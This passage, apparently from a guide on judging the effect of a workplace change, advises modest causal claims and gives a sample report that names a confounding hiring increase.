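Even with these measures, other changes could explain the result. Bono and colleagues had matched control organisations and still described their result as an association. A single team with only its old records for comparison should claim less. A fair report might read: "Analysts closed network tickets about 10% faster after the launch, compared with email tickets. We also hired five analysts that quarter, and we can't tell how much of the change is due to them."
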